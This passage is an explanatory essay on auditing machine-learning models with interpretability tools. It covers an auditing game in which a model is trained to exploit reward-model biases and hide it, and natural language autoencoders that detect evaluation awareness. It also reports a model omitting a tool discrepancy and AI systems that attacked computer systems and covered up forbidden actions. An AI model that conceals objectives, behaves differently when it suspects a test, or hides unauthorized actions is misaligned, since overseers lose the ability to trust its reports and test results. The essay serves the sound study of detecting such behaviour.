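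None of the changes to the rules had a statistically clear effect on accuracy, but the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed. In pilot studies, people with a time limit made many more mistakes. Lage and colleagues expect that people would make more errors, rather than take longer, if time were short, as it is in most audits. The researchers also excluded people who failed the practice questions and ended up with 367 of their 900 recruits, so the results describe people who could already do the task.

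The counterfactual task was the hardest. It took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation, and in the experiment on length, the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth to a quarter as high. It is also the task closest to the regulator's question, since participants had to judge whether changing one fact would change the verdict. The auditor has to judge this for every possible application using approximate descriptions of the features, whereas the participants had one alien to consider and at most ten exact rules.

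### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

Every participant in that experiment had the true rules, but an auditor also has to notice when a description or the model itself is wrong. According to Lage and colleagues, a 2017 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others found that people predicted a housing-price model's outputs less accurately when its explanation was longer or when they couldn't see inside the model, even after many examples.

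An auditor can predict a model's outputs and still miss its mistakes. If a model overvalues every flat with three bathrooms, someone who simulates it perfectly will reproduce the error each time. To notice the error, she needs her own estimate of what the flat is worth, and seeing more of the model might make her less likely to form one. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of medical decision support in which Bussone and others found that overly detailed explanations increased people's trust in the system but also led them to rely on it too much. With short explanations or none, people didn't over-rely on the system, but they also trusted it less.

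### The hidden objective

For language models, researchers have tested auditors more directly by planting a problem and asking people to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective and had teams search for it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model of this kind, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, acquired its objective.

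The first stage of training included invented documents about a fictional paper, supposedly from a group at the University of Oxford, that lists 52 biases of reward models. These are the separate models that score a language model's answers during training. According to the paper, they give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, for example, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The second stage trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor who notices that the model adds chocolate to recipes has found a symptom. To succeed, she has to find the common cause, which is that the model does whatever it has learned will score highly with reward models.

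Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that success in earlier work on this task depended crucially on access to the training data. Interpretability tools helped mainly by leading the auditor to the documents. When Bricken and others later replaced the human auditors with AI agents, the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the planted model's own training data but failed with one trained on text that didn't include the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that sparse autoencoders may therefore have worked here as a complicated way of searching the data.

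This was a sensible way to find the objective, but it provides little evidence about condition (d). The documents describe the biases in plain English, so an auditor who finds the documents doesn't have to trace any chain of features. She also couldn't count on finding such documents in a real case. A bank's model could learn to rely on district because applicants from some districts repaid less often, even if no training document mentioned that reliance.

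### Translating activations into English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built natural language autoencoders to try to avoid needing the training data. These turn an activation vector into a few short paragraphs of English rather than a list of features that somebody has to label.

It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation vector $h$ and produces a text $z$. The reconstructor receives only the text and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the average squared error

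$$\|h - R(z)\|^2,$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt. A copy of the original model can't read its own activations in this way at first, and outputs nonsense. The researchers therefore started by training both parts on summaries that another model had written of the text leading up to each activation. After this stage, the reconstructions accounted for about 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations. Further training raised this to between 60 and 80 per cent.

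The error formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code in which "chocolate" stood for something else. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. If the models had been using a code that depended on exact wording, the reconstructions should have become much worse, but they became only slightly worse.

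A more serious problem is that the texts contain false statements. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that statements about general topics were correct about 64 per cent of the time, and specific quotations or numbers only 24 per cent. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the text named a source that the passage never mentions. Anyone can catch these errors by comparing the statement with the passage, but nobody can check a statement about what the model was computing in this way. The researchers rely more on themes than on details, and they give more weight to statements that recur at several neighbouring tokens, which are true more often.

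### What the translations revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method before it released Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In each of the five cases that the researchers examined, the translated activations repeatedly mentioned the language of the answer well before the model used it, and almost never mentioned any other foreign language. In the Russian case, these references began before any plausible hint in the prompt, such as the word "vodka". The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

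In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The translations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The researchers learned what to look for from the translations and used the graph to trace it.

The most extensive results concern evaluation awareness, in which a model represents its situation as a test. If a model behaves well only when it does this, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted it as showing awareness if the translation of any of them referred to a test. This happened on 26 per cent of problems from a well-known coding benchmark, but in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations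 with Claude. In a test of destructive behaviour while coding, it happened 16 per cent of the time, although the model never mentioned a test in its written output.

Nobody can check these figures against the true rates, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the figures changed as expected. They fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. They rose when the researchers added a direction representing "being tested" to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted it. This is decent evidence that the method detects something real, though the researchers don't claim that 26 per cent is the true rate.

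The translations can miss something the model has openly stated, so an auditor could conclude little when they show no sign that the model is aware of being tested. In a scenario that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, Opus 4.6's written responses mentioned a possible test more often than the translations did. Sampling is part of the reason. If the relevant passage takes up 20 tokens of a 3,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens has only about a 28 per cent chance of including any of it. But the researchers also looked at tokens right next to the written remark, and those translations didn't mention a test either.

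### Audits without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the hidden objective, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. It could talk to the model with the planted objective and, depending on the condition, use a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, or search the training data. They had trained both autoencoders on generic text without the invented documents. The auditor succeeded if its report established that the model had information about reward model biases as a documented phenomenon.

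Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time when they had the natural language autoencoder, and less than 3 per cent of the time when they had only the other tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and found references to known biases of reward models in the translated activations.

Natural language autoencoders also raised the auditor's success rate when it had access to all the training data. They made no difference when it could search only the data from the first stage, which contained the invented documents. The auditor often searched for "reward model" and found these documents almost at once. More information can evidently make automated auditors worse too, since those with only the first-stage data did better than those with everything. Auditors with everything tended to look for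 the cause in the later stages of training, which contained nothing as explicit.

The success without training data needs two qualifications. The verbaliser started as a copy of the planted model, so training on the invented documents had already shaped its weights. This is fair, since a real auditor with access to the weights could do the same. The choice of layer is a bigger problem, because an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which one to choose. The researchers trained their autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for biases of reward models. The output of an autoencoder at a later layer mentioned individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not reward models.

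A success rate of 12 to 15 per cent is useful for finding a problem, because an auditor can run the audit many times and check whatever turns up, but it is much less useful for showing that there is no problem. Suppose an auditor puts the chance of a hidden objective at 10 per cent, and each run would find one 13 per cent of the time. A run that finds nothing lowers the chance only to about 8.8 per cent. Twenty such runs would lower it to about 0.7 per cent if they were independent, but runs that use the same tool at the same layer are not, since they tend to miss the same things. The rate was also measured on an objective that the training documents had spelled out in English, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be unable to put some of its own information into words, such as the trigger for a planted behaviour.

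### Single states and nested mechanisms

The verbaliser reads one activation vector at one layer, so it doesn't trace a nested mechanism. Its inventors say it provides no insight into how representations combine across layers or what algorithm the model follows. If a translation mentions the applicant's district, the auditor learns that the model probably represents the district at that point, but not which features that representation came from or whether it affects the score. She can test the effect by editing the translation and feeding the change back into the model. In one test, the researchers changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and the model's poem changed accordingly about half of the time.

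So these audits succeed largely by avoiding condition (d), since reading a paragraph about one state doesn't require holding thousands of parts in mind. This helps with the easiest of the auditor's three claims, that something contributes to a behaviour, because she can then test the contribution directly. It doesn't let her go through all the paths by which the district could reach the score.

Even reading single states soon becomes too much for a person. Each translation is about 500 tokens long, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens, roughly the most that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider practical, would produce five million tokens of explanation for one layer. Other language models therefore have to do most of the reading, as they did in Cammarata's audit of neurons. In the work on evaluation awareness, a language model graded the translations, and two of the researchers checked 186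 of them by hand and agreed with the grader 97 per cent of the time.

A program can keep track of far more parts than a person can, so the main question about an automated auditor is whether its judgements are reliable. The hand-checked sample is good evidence of reliability on this task, because a person can read the translation and see whether it mentions a test. An automated auditor that combined several hundred feature descriptions into a verdict about the loan model would be harder to check, because the person checking it would have to combine them herself. She could instead ask for a proof and check it with a simple program, but descriptions in English aren't exact enough to support a proof.

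### Reviewing the reviewers

An auditor also has to decide which published findings about a model she can rely on. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, the 2026 paper with the checklist, starts from the two conflicting explanations of how networks combine shuffles. Both had passed peer review, and a third paper was needed to show that each was partly right. The 2026 paper proposes that researchers keep reviewing findings after publication, on a shared platform that would collect failed replications, small counterexamples and criticisms. These now tend to get lost in private messages and forum threads. Guidelines would develop from whatever repeatedly proves useful on the platform.

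The paper suggests general guidelines, such as reporting negative cases, and others for particular methods. If someone claims that a feature represents a concept, a reviewer should check whether it fails to respond to some instances of that concept. This matters a great deal for claims that a concept is absent, since an auditor can't learn anything from an inactive district feature about the applicants it fails to respond to. If the evidence comes from activation patching, the reviewer should vary the prompts, because the choice of prompt or measure can change which components look important.

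A finding can meet such guidelines and still mislead. For example, the paper's minimality condition requires that removing any single component from a circuit makes it match the model less well. The three-component circuit in the toy network that always outputs $x_2$ meets this condition, but it could lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that the district matters. The paper warns against treating guidelines as definitive checklists and says that nobody should trust the system until researchers have tested it in practice.

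Its most useful idea for nested models is probably to record what each claim depends on. Interpretability findings build on one another much as features do. For example, researchers who cite a circuit for spotting repeated words also rely on the descriptions of the attention heads in it. When Cammarata withdrew his account of the dog neurons that seemed to store a car, such a record would have shown which later findings relied on that account. An auditor could then have rechecked only those findings.

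### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its original aim (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had mainly tried to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. Over the previous year, it had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models for misbehaviour that they don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues some basic research on how models work and generalise.

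One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. Investigators need to learn what led to these incidents sooner than a full decomposition would allow.

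Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress by results. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that his team spent the first half of 2024 improving scores for how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, and that he learned little from it. In another project, subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another worked, while several more elaborate methods were useless.

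Monitoring has a further advantage for an auditor. She no longer has to show that the model never uses the district, only that somebody will notice when it does, and she has to consider only the applications people actually submit. But she needs a reliable signal that the model is using the district, and false alarms could far outnumber real cases. If the model uses the district in one decision in 10,000, and the monitor wrongly flags one in 100 of the others, she will have about 100 false alarms for every real case.

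The older aim is worth keeping too, because monitoring and root-cause analysis begin only after something has started to go wrong. A monitor also detects only what its designers thought to look for. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that we might understand how AI systems work before they become overwhelmingly powerful, which would require finding problems that nobody has yet seen. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* complains that much of the field no longer even aspires to solve misalignment. The complaint is too harsh on work that has already traced a fault to its source in the training data, but it is partly right. No improvement in monitoring would give the regulator the assurance she asked for, because a monitor cannot detect a mechanism that has never been active.

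The newer methods still depend on older work. Researchers used an earlier study of the model's features to choose the layer at which the natural language autoencoder found the hidden objective. When the translations suggested that Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 in advance, the researchers checked with an attribution graph. The translations get specific details right only 24 per cent of the time, so they need such independent checks. If nobody maintains the tools for tracing mechanisms, auditors will have fewer ways to find out when a plausible paragraph about a model is wrong.
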